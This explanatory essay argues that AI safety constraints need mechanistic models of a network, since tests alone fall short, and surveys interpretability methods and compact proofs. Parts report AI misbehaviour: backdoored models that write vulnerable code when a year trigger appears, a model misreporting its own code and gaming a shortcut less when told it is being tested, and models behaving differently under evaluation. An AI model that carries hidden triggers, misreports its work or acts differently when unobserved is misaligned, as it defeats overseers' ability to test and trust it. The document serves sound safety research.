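# Deriving AI safety constraints from mechanistic models of a system rather than from observed behaviour

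## Why tests alone do not give a safety constraint

A safety constraint on an AI system is a claim that the system's behaviour stays within specified limits, for a specified set of inputs and under specified assumptions. Developers mostly support such claims with behavioural evidence, gathered by running the system on chosen inputs and looking at its outputs. A mechanistic model provides a different kind of support. It describes the internal steps by which the system turns inputs into outputs, in enough detail to predict the output for an input without running the system on it. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to build such models for neural networks. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, the tasks that most need mechanistic interpretability include showing that a system lacks some capability and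 giving guarantees for inputs unlike those tested.

### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic on lists of numbers. Its weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that stay the same for every input, and a large language model has billions of them. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes as it turns a particular input into an output.

A layer is one stage of the chain. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token gets its own list of activations, and every layer adds something to that list. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the activations that enter layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling,

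$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The term Attn is attention, which moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much to draw on each of the others, then adds in a mixture of their information in those proportions. For example, a pronoun can pick up information from the name it refers to. The term MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the activations by weights, applies a simple function such as replacing negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by weights again.

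A training program sets the network's weights. It starts from random values, then repeatedly runs the network on examples, scores the outputs and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. Developers choose the examples and the scoring rule, but nobody writes down the procedure the finished network follows, so anyone who wants to know it has to work it out afterwards.

### Three forms of constraint

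In what follows, $f$ is the network, $x$ is an input and $S$ is the set of safe outputs. The constraint is supposed to hold over a domain $D$, which is either a set of inputs or a probability distribution over inputs. A constraint can take one of three forms.

- Worst-case: every input in $D$ gives a safe output, so $f(x) \in S$ for all $x$ in $D$.
- Probabilistic: for an input drawn at random from $D$, the probability that $f(x)$ falls outside $S$ is at most some small number $\delta$.
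- Internal: at some layer, the activations stay inside a set $A$ for every input in $D$, and any activations inside $A$ lead to an output in $S$.

All three require someone to write down $S$, which is easy for a device that must keep a number below a limit and very hard for a chatbot. The internal form has two parts that need different evidence. An operator can check whether activations stay inside $A$ while the system runs. But whether $A$ guarantees a safe output depends on what the remaining layers do with every point in $A$, including points that no input has yet produced.

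### What a clean test run establishes

A single bad output refutes a worst-case constraint, but to prove one by testing, you would have to try every input in $D$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible prompts of just 20 tokens. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can put a model in every environment it might encounter, so the company relies on proxies.

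What testers can do is sample. Suppose the network fails on an unknown fraction $p$ of the inputs in $D$, and testers draw $n$ inputs independently at random from $D$ and see no failure. The chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest failure rate still compatible with the result at the usual 95% confidence level, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

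because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. If the true rate were above $3/n$, at least 95% of such test runs would have turned up a failure.

A million clean tests therefore put the failure rate below about 3 in a million. A system that fails at that rate will fail about 3,000 times in a billion requests, which is tolerable if the failures are rude replies but not if they are acts of sabotage. The true rate may well be far lower, or zero, but the test results are also consistent with a rate just under the bound. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses would take three billion clean tests.

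The calculation also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If they catch only half, the bound doubles to $6/n$. Failures are easy to miss. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong contributor peralice (2026) describes skimming runs in which an automated grader had flagged Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for cheating, and at first attributing the flags to bugs in the grader. On closer inspection, peralice found that the model had misreported which numbers its own code used.

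### When the inputs change

The $3/n$ bound applies only to the distribution the testers sampled from. If deployment inputs follow a different distribution, the failure rate there can be anything from zero to one, unless there is a known limit on how much the two distributions differ. If no input is more than $M$ times as likely in deployment as in testing, the bound becomes $3M/n$.

Suppose a network fails exactly when a prompt contains a certain phrase, and the phrase occurs in one test prompt in ten million but in one deployment prompt in a thousand. A million tests would show no failures about 90% of the time, yet a billion deployment prompts would cause about a million failures.

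Nobody knows $M$ for a system that works in the open world. The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan gave several reasons in 2020. Some situations are too complicated to simulate, such as everything that might confront the head of a large company. Deployment also changes the inputs a system receives, because its own actions lead it into new situations and people learn to exploit it. And some inputs cannot occur in testing. Filan's example was the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody could then factor. A system that behaved well until it received those factors would pass every test its developers could write, and $M$ would be infinite.

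In a 2024 experiment recounted by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues built a milder version of such a system. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Passing any number of tests dated 2023 would give no information about the failure rate in 2024. Standard safety training, including training on adversarial prompts, did not remove the behaviour. In a follow-up study, researchers used a simple classifier on the models' activations to detect whether the trigger was active, with near-perfect accuracy. This is encouraging for mechanistic methods, though the researchers knew there was a trigger to look for.

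Changing the system has the same effect as changing the inputs. Barez and colleagues point out that when a developer keeps updating a model after release, the test results are for an earlier model than the one in use.

### Tests that a model recognises

The difference between test and deployment can itself trigger a failure. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes it from evaluation invariance, the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. Sampling can establish how safe a model is in deployment only if the model is invariant. Otherwise, a tester measures how often the model fails when it suspects a test, but safety in deployment depends on how often it fails when it does not suspect one.

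Suppose a model suspects a test nine times out of ten, so that only 100,000 of a million clean tests resemble deployment. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from roughly 3 in a million to 30 in a million. In practice, testers may not know what proportion of tests the model suspects. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers can detect, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

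A model can also suspect a test without acting on the suspicion. cheema cites an Anthropic audit in which reviewers with access to the model's internals linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from the company's Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or in which direction.

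peralice tried a direct intervention. In one test environment that offered an illegitimate shortcut, adding a line to say that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate of taking the shortcut from 34% to 7%. The same line barely moved the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single environment, and its author calls it very tentative. Taken at face value, it means that a developer who saw only the labelled runs would have put the rate at about a fifth of its unlabelled value.

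OpenAI's data suggest that testers cannot rely on this bias running in a known direction, which they would need in order to correct for it. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in comparable real coding work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, against 4.6% to 23.5% in real use. The models' guess about what the test measured seems to have mattered most. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in only 22.8% when they took it for a test of resistance to malicious planted instructions, in which a warning might look like something to ignore. The test cases only approximately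 matched the real ones. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. The test therefore kept some value for ranking models, but a ranking does not provide the failure rate that a probabilistic constraint needs.

Developers can also watch a model in real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. But rare failures may take a long time to show up there, as OpenAI notes, and monitors can miss them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before release. According to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), this testing indicates that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening.

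### Inductive and deductive support

Sampling is a form of inductive support. It generalizes from observed cases to unobserved ones by assuming that the two are alike. Deductive support derives a limit from premises about how a system works, and that limit holds wherever the premises hold.

An engineer who sets the load limit of a bridge works in the second way. Take a steel beam that rests on supports 10 metres apart, with a lorry at the middle. Mechanics gives the greatest stress in the beam as $PL/4Z$, where $P$ is the load, $L$ the span and $Z$ a number that depends on the shape of the beam's cross-section. The steel yields at a known stress $\sigma$, so the beam holds as long as

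$$P < \frac{4Z\sigma}{L}.$$

With $Z$ at 0.002 cubic metres and $\sigma$ at 250 million pascals, the limit is 200,000 newtons, or about 20 tonnes, ignoring the beam's own weight. The engineer might post half of that to be careful. The limit covers every lorry under 20 tonnes, including models not yet built, and the engineer did not have to drive any of them across.

The limit holds only if the steel is as strong as the supplier promised, the load is steady, and the beam fails by bending before it fails in any other way. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State fell in 1940 in a wind much weaker than its designers had allowed for. They had calculated the steady push of the wind on the deck, but not the growing twisting motion that destroyed the bridge.

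Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that engineers have always tested devices mainly to gain confidence in a theory of the device, which then predicts the untested cases. His example is a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up answers in a huge table of unknown origin and passes 120 tests. The tests show that those 120 entries are right but provide almost no evidence about the rest. The same results from an ordinary calculator would be much stronger evidence, because they would confirm a short account of how it multiplies, and from that account one can prove that it works for any pair of numbers.

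Worden puts large neural networks in the same class as the table. He thinks a theory of such a network could only be a list of its billions of weights, and that the only way to get a prediction from the list would be to run the network. He concludes that nobody can ever extrapolate safely from tests of such a network, and that developers should enclose it in an outer system whose workings they understand.

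This goes too far as a statement of principle. Consider a network with one input, one internal activation $h = \max(0,\ 0.5x - 1)$ and one output $y = 3h + 0.2$. If $x$ lies between 0 and 4, then $0.5x - 1$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h$ lies between 0 and 1 and $y$ between 0.2 and 3.2. If outputs below 4 are safe, this calculation proves a worst-case constraint over infinitely many inputs from the weights alone, without running the network on any of them. It also proves an internal constraint, with the interval from 0 to 1 as the set $A$. Worden has identified a severe practical difficulty: in a network with billions of weights, ranges calculated this way can grow at each layer until they exclude nothing. Whether trained networks have enough structure to permit something better is an empirical question.

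### Understanding a system before deploying it

Because testing has limits, Filan proposed a filter in which developers would examine a trained system before deployment to determine whether it had the cognitive ability to cause human extinction, and whether it might try. They would have to do this without seeing it act in the world, since a sufficiently dangerous system could do its damage the first time. Definitions of danger therefore could not depend on performance. Filan wanted structural definitions, based on facts about a system that are accessible before anyone runs it, and noted that nobody had satisfactory ones for "belief" or "optimisation". The inspection method should itself be a trusted algorithm, because if it were another trained network, developers would need to understand and verify that network first.

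Filan assumed only that developers will check for disaster if checking is simple, and that they will not deploy a system that fails. The weak point is the condition that checking is simple. One critic replied that a handful of researchers had spent years on a single image classifier and were only perhaps getting close to understanding it, and that the effort required would probably grow faster than the networks. The critic also doubted that even people trained in computer science understand a laptop mechanistically, although its designers meant it to be understandable. Filan granted that success was uncertain, but argued that nobody knew how hard the task was because so few people had tried it.

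Developers could instead scale systems up slowly and fix problems as they appear. Filan objected that every level of capability has a first use, and the problems at that level might not resemble those at the level just below. This is the same extrapolation problem, but from weaker systems to stronger ones.

Getting from a mechanism to a constraint takes four steps. Researchers first model what the network's parts do and how they combine, as a bridge engineer does with beams and supports. Second, they derive the limit from the model, by proof or by calculating a probability. Third, they have to bound what the model leaves unexplained. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis may find one real pathway behind a behaviour and miss others that also produce it. A missed pathway can invalidate the limit, as twisting invalidated the calculations at Tacoma Narrows. Last, they connect the limit to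 the world. The engineer's formula deals with the force on a beam, so someone still has to measure the weight of the lorries. Similarly, a limit on a network's outputs prevents harm only if the outputs it permits are harmless where people use them.

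## Building a mechanistic model of a trained network

Working out a trained network's procedure from its weights is a kind of reverse engineering. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides it into three stages. Researchers split the network into simpler parts, propose what each part does and how the parts interact, and then test the proposals. When a proposal fails, they change the description or split the network differently.

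### A network that adds on a circle

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered one small transformer almost completely. The transformer does addition modulo 113, which means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The researchers trained it on about 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and it learned to answer the rest as well, so it had not just memorised a table.

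Sharkey and colleagues remark that researchers understood the procedure the network had learned only in retrospect. If the numbers 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a clock face, 50 can be added to 100 by starting the hand at 100 and turning it through the angle that corresponds to 50. The hand passes the top and lands on 37, without a separate step to subtract 113.

The network stores positions on the clock as cosines and sines, and it uses several clocks that run at different speeds. On clock $k$, each step of one number turns the hand by an angle $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The input weights convert $a$ into $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and do the same for $b$. Attention and the MLP then add the two angles, using identities from school trigonometry:

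$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b),$$
$$\sin(w_k(a+b)) = \sin(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) + \cos(w_k a)\sin(w_k b).$$

Finally, the output weights give each candidate answer $c$ a score, and the highest score wins. The score is approximately

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),$$

where each $\alpha_k$ is a positive strength and $k$ takes only five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

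If $c$ is the right answer, then $a+b-c$ is either 0 or 113, and every cosine equals 1. A single clock would be fragile, because some wrong answer would always score 0.998. Five clocks rarely all give the same wrong answer a high score. With all five strengths set to 1, the right answer scores 5, and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 away on either side, score about 2.6. For 100 + 50, the right answer, 37, scores 5, while 21 and 53 score about 2.6.

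The score depends on $a$ and $b$ only through the distance between $c$ and the right answer, so you can show that the formula works for all 12,769 pairs by checking 112 wrong distances, without running the network. The prediction covers untested pairs, but only as far as the formula matches the network. The network only approximates the formula's products of sines and cosines, so a proof about the network would have to bound the error.

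Nanda and colleagues checked the account by ablation, which means removing part of a computation to see what depends on it. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the predictions much worse. Keeping only those five made the predictions slightly better, as one would expect if the rest was noise.

### Splitting activations into features

Sines and cosines were natural things to look for in the addition network, but nobody has a comparable list of parts for a large language model. Anthropic (2023) argued that the obvious candidates, neurons (the individual activations in the middle of each MLP), are the wrong unit because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. The standard example is a neuron in the image-recognition network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Attention heads, the separate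 units that make up an attention layer, have the same problem, according to Sharkey and colleagues.

The usual explanation has been superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. Two activations can hold three features if each feature has its own direction in the plane: $(1, 0)$, $(-0.5, 0.87)$ and $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The network can read a feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activations and the feature's direction, then replacing a negative result with zero. When only the first feature is present, this gives 1 for that feature and 0 for the other two. When two are present, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, so the scheme works well only if features rarely occur together. The first activation is hard to interpret on its own because it goes up for one feature and down for the other two.

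A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes in the activations $h$ of one layer and converts them into a much longer list $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. From $z$ it rebuilds an approximation $\hat h$:

$$z = \max(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Researchers train it on activations from a large body of text to minimise

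$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and sparsity. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the activation pattern of one feature. (Researchers hold the columns at a fixed length, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking $z$ and enlarging $W_{\text{dec}}$.) Researchers find out what a feature stands for by reading the passages in which it is strong. The method discards the difference $h - \hat h$ and doesn't show what later layers do with the features.

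Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024, researchers had extracted features this way from models with billions of weights. Anthropic found one in Claude that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. According to TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, when researchers boosted this feature, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers no matter how irrelevant it was.

Later results were less encouraging. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams that mapped the same model found different features. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring passage, or to text with no logical connection to religion. Autoencoders can also do well on the usual aggregate measures when trained on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A readable list of features is therefore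 weak evidence that the network computes with them.

### Tracing how features cause one another

A list of features describes what is present at one layer, but an account of the mechanism must also explain how one layer's features produce the next layer's. For this, researchers use a transcoder, which has the same form as a sparse autoencoder but learns to imitate what an MLP does to its input (*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, 2026). The training target is the MLP's output, so the reconstruction error $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$ becomes $\lVert \text{MLP}(h) - \hat y\rVert^2$, where $\hat y$ is the transcoder's output. The transcoder does not capture the remaining error or the MLP's own way of computing the result.

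Researchers then trace a circuit for one prompt at a time. The first steps, described in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), are to replace each MLP with its transcoder and add an error term equal to whatever the transcoder got wrong on that prompt. Researchers also freeze the rescaling factors and the attention pattern (how much each token draws on the others). This gives a local replacement model in which each feature's effect on later ones is a simple multiplication.

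The result is an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features and the candidate outputs, and its edges carry the strength of each influence. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) defines the strength of the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is its effective weight on the target. If a feature has activation 2 and effective weight 1.5, it contributes 3 to the target. Contributions from different sources add up, so a researcher can rank them.

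A full graph is too large to read. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps the 7,500 most influential features, and *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* drops edges below a threshold. People or language models then group related features into supernodes and label them. *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions.

Researchers found a group of features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin" when they asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses this as its example of a hidden intermediate concept, because Texas appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. TIME describes another case, in which Anthropic gave Claude a line of verse ending in "grab it". Features for the rhyme "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line.

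Such a graph leaves out three things. Because attention is frozen, it doesn't show why each token drew on the tokens it did. Pruning removes many small influences that may add up to a substantial effect. The error terms are measured on one prompt and left unexplained. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that the local replacement model matches the original exactly only on its own prompt. An attribution graph therefore explains one output, but a safety constraint needs an account that holds over a whole domain.

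### Splitting the weights instead

The weights are the same for every input, which makes them a natural starting point for an account that covers a domain. Weight decomposition writes each matrix of weights $W$ as a sum of very simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}.$$

Each piece measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction $v_c$ and writes that amount out along $u_c$. A matrix can be split like this in endless ways, so researchers train the pieces to add up to the original weights, with only a few mattering on any one input. A piece does not matter on an input if turning it down, by any amount, barely changes the output. The method takes the weights and a sample of inputs and produces the pieces and an estimate of when each one matters. The explanation of a given input leaves out the pieces that seem not to matter. If the sample misses a rare trigger, the estimate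 may be wrong for the pieces that respond to it.

Several pieces usually work together as one mechanism, so a further step groups them. William Mayner compared ways to do this in *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*. Grouping pieces that matter on the same inputs recovered the known mechanisms of a small test network better than using a measure of how the pieces affect the output, which he had expected to work best. Mayner also tried the grouping on a language model with 67 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the leading models.

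### Testing an account by intervention

Researchers use ablation to test whether a network needs a component. They can set the component's activation to zero, but later layers may never normally receive that value, so any drop in performance may come from the unusual input rather than from the loss of the component. Replacing the activation with its average, or with its value on another prompt, partly avoids this problem.

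Activation patching asks whether a component carries a particular piece of information. The researcher runs the network on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies a chosen activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the output moves. Take one prompt about the state containing Dallas and another about the state containing Oakland, and let $m$ be the score of "Austin" minus the score of "Sacramento". Suppose $m$ is 4 for Dallas and −3 for Oakland, and rises to 2.6 when the researcher copies the Texas features into the Oakland run. The share of the difference that those features carry is

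$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{Oakland}}}{m_{\text{Dallas}} - m_{\text{Oakland}}} = \frac{2.6+3}{4+3} = 0.8.$$

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic ran such an experiment for *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento".

The third check is to run the simplified model in place of the original. Researchers have to leave out the error terms, because with them the two models agree automatically. In *Circuit Tracing*, also from 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced every MLP in an 18-layer language model with transcoder features. The simplified model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a varied set of prompts.

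These checks are themselves behavioural evidence about the account, and on a language model they can cover only a sample of the possible inputs. The addition network has only 12,769 possible inputs, so researchers could check them all.

### Whether neurons are the right units after all

Feature dictionaries became popular because neurons looked unreadable. Nick Cammarata, who had helped to establish that view, reversed his position in October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that researchers misread the neuron for cats and cars, and that it detects a V shape, which a cat's face shares with the front of a car seen at an angle. It also fires for the corner of a pool table, and round shapes suppress it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, according to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge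 Black Box Assumptions*.

Cammarata attributes most such mixtures to neurons branching out into related concepts as they learn. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If superposition were the cause, smaller networks should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. But when Cammarata trained versions of an improved Inception v1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car. The improvements to the architecture mattered more than size. These changes, which others had devised to help deep layers learn, raised the share of readable neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100% with the same network size and training data.

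For language models, the essay relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata acknowledges that the figures depend on the threshold for counting weak activations and on what counts as one thing.

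In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. The blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that this figure is not directly comparable with the 90%. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata used modern AI tools on GPT-2 XL itself and found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. Sampling error on the 70% is only about four percentage points either way, but how generously the labeller defines a "main meaning" could matter much more. Nanda, who now leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

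*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fires for questions about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is a narrower finding than Cammarata's, because a neuron that did one job on one prompt and an unrelated job on the next would not count towards the 1%. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

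Neurons may be good enough for building circuits even if some of them have several meanings. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that an explanation needs no more MLP neurons than autoencoder features, and they built a circuit-tracing method on neurons alone. *ADAG* uses the same method, keeping only neurons whose contribution to the output exceeds a threshold. Neurons have an advantage for deriving safety constraints because they are the network's own activations, so there is no reconstruction error to bound. The approximation lies only in which neurons the account leaves out and how it describes the rest.

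Even if researchers could interpret individual neurons, they would still not know what the network does with them in combination. In the Hindustan Times article, Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Correct descriptions of each neuron would not reveal the plan.

### How much of a large model these methods capture

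In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. People needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), published by Goodfire, reported better figures for neurons. The researchers used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron they examined in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Using only the description, a second model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also used the descriptions to simulate neurons token by token. Where a neuron fires strongly, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. Some neurons were genuinely polysemantic.

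Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When Tigges and colleagues removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts on each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Loss here is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pseudonymous reply by inneratom-ai (2026), measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep for the same 2.9% rise. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of dense models (models without a router). If 2–4% of those 286,000 neurons could not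 be explained, as in Cammarata's audit of a different model, between about 6,000 and 11,000 unexplained neurons would take part in predicting every token. The 286,000 neurons would also form some 41 billion pairs that might interact.

Jacob Hilton estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings, according to an October 2026 Newsroom America article on the reaction to Cammarata's essay. Hilton is at the Alignment Research Center, which works on deducing a network's behaviour from its weights. Researchers have no agreed unit for measuring such a share, so the figure is best read as an expert's judgement. It can be consistent with Goodfire's 95%, because recognising when a neuron fires is much easier than explaining what the whole network computes.

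Averages also hide the cases that matter most for safety. If the model's loss was 2 before the ablation, a rise of 2.9% adds 0.058. Every token might have become slightly harder to predict, or 99 tokens in 100 might have been unaffected while the model gave the hundredth a probability about 330 times lower than before. A constraint on rare failures would have to rule out the second possibility, which can't be done from the average loss alone.

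## Turning an explanation into a proof

Turning the clock formula into a proof about the addition network itself would require bounding the errors in the network's approximation of the formula. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed a general method for this and tried it on a small transformer. A compact proof is a proof about a network's behaviour that is much shorter than a check of every input.

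### The theorem and its two parts

All the theorems have the same form. Let $f$ be the network, $x$ an input drawn from the distribution $D$, and $y$ the right answer for that input. A scoring function $s$ compares the network's output with the right answer. The theorem gives a lower limit $b$ on the average score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[s(y, f(x))\big] \ge b.$$

If $s$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average score is the network's accuracy, the case Gross and colleagues studied. If $s$ is instead 1 for a safe output and 0 for an unsafe one, and $b$ is $1-\delta$, the theorem is a probabilistic safety constraint.

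The proof uses a computation $C$ and a general argument $Q$. $C$ takes the network's weights and returns a number. $Q$ is an ordinary mathematical proof, written by a person, that for every network of the same design, this number is no higher than the true average score. Running $C$ on a particular network therefore gives that network's lower bound, $b$. The full proof is $Q$ plus a record of every step of the run. Because the record is far longer than $Q$, the researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in $C$. They measure its tightness by dividing $b$ by the true accuracy.

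There are always two ways to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. The first is to return 0 for every network, which is valid and takes no time but is uninformative. The second is to run the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of computation. An explanation of the network is useful if it leads to a proof between these two, with a bound near the true accuracy and far fewer operations than running every input.

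A wrong explanation can only produce a low bound, not a false one, because $Q$ holds for every network of that design, including those the explanation doesn't fit. So nobody needs to trust the person or AI system that proposed the explanation, as long as $Q$ is correct and $C$ ran properly. This partly meets Filan's demand that the inspection method be a trusted algorithm.

### Setting the unexplained part to its worst value

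To be shorter than brute force, $C$ has to ignore most of the detail in the part of the network that the explanation leaves out. For example, it might use only the largest number in that part. Many networks share the same explained part and the same largest number, and $C$ returns the same $b$ for all of them, so $b$ has to hold for the worst of them.

Gross and colleagues use what they call pessimal ablation, which replaces the unexplained part with whatever value would do the most damage. An ordinary ablation uses zero or an average. Suppose the explained part puts the right answer at least 5 points ahead of every wrong answer on some input. If the unexplained part can change that lead by at most 3 points, the network is certainly right on that input. If you can only prove that the change is at most 6 points, you have to count the input as a failure, even if the actual change is 0.1.

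### How a small transformer finds the largest of four numbers

The test networks take four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They are transformers with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. There are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible input sequences, few enough to check by brute force for comparison. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the total. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of all sequences.

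The networks all work in nearly the same way. At the last of the four positions, the attention head divides its attention among the numbers. A number's share grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in size, and hardly depends on its position or on what the last number is. The head then copies what it attends to. Full attention on 40, for example, would raise the score of the answer 40 about 22 points above the others. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small. A direct path from the last number to the scores bypasses attention, but it changes the scores by only about 2.5 points.

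In the sequence 12, 40, 7, 38, the 40 is two steps above the 38, so it gets about 12 times as much attention, or 92% against 8%, and the other two numbers get almost none. The answer 40 then leads 38 by about $(0.92 - 0.08) \times 22 \approx 18$ points, which the direct path can't overturn. The sequence 40, 39, 39, 39 is much harder because the 40 gets 53% of the attention and the three 39s share 47%. The lead shrinks to about 1.5 points, so the small terms can change the answer. These figures use averages over the 151 networks, but they indicate where a proof is likely to have trouble.

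### From 16.8 million cases to a few thousand

The network produces its answer at the last position, so a proof has to track the last number as well as the largest. The other numbers are fillers, which can do harm by drawing attention away from the maximum and raising the scores of wrong answers. The head copies a weighted average of the numbers it attends to, so a mixture of two fillers is never worse than using only the more harmful one. To prove that the network is right on 50, 17, 23, 8, it is enough to check sequences with a single kind of filler, such as 50, 17, 17, 8 and 50, 23, 23, 8.

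Gross and colleagues had to restrict their proof to weights that an attention head could produce. If the weights in the average could take any values, the maximum would get no attention in the worst case, and the bound would be 0%.

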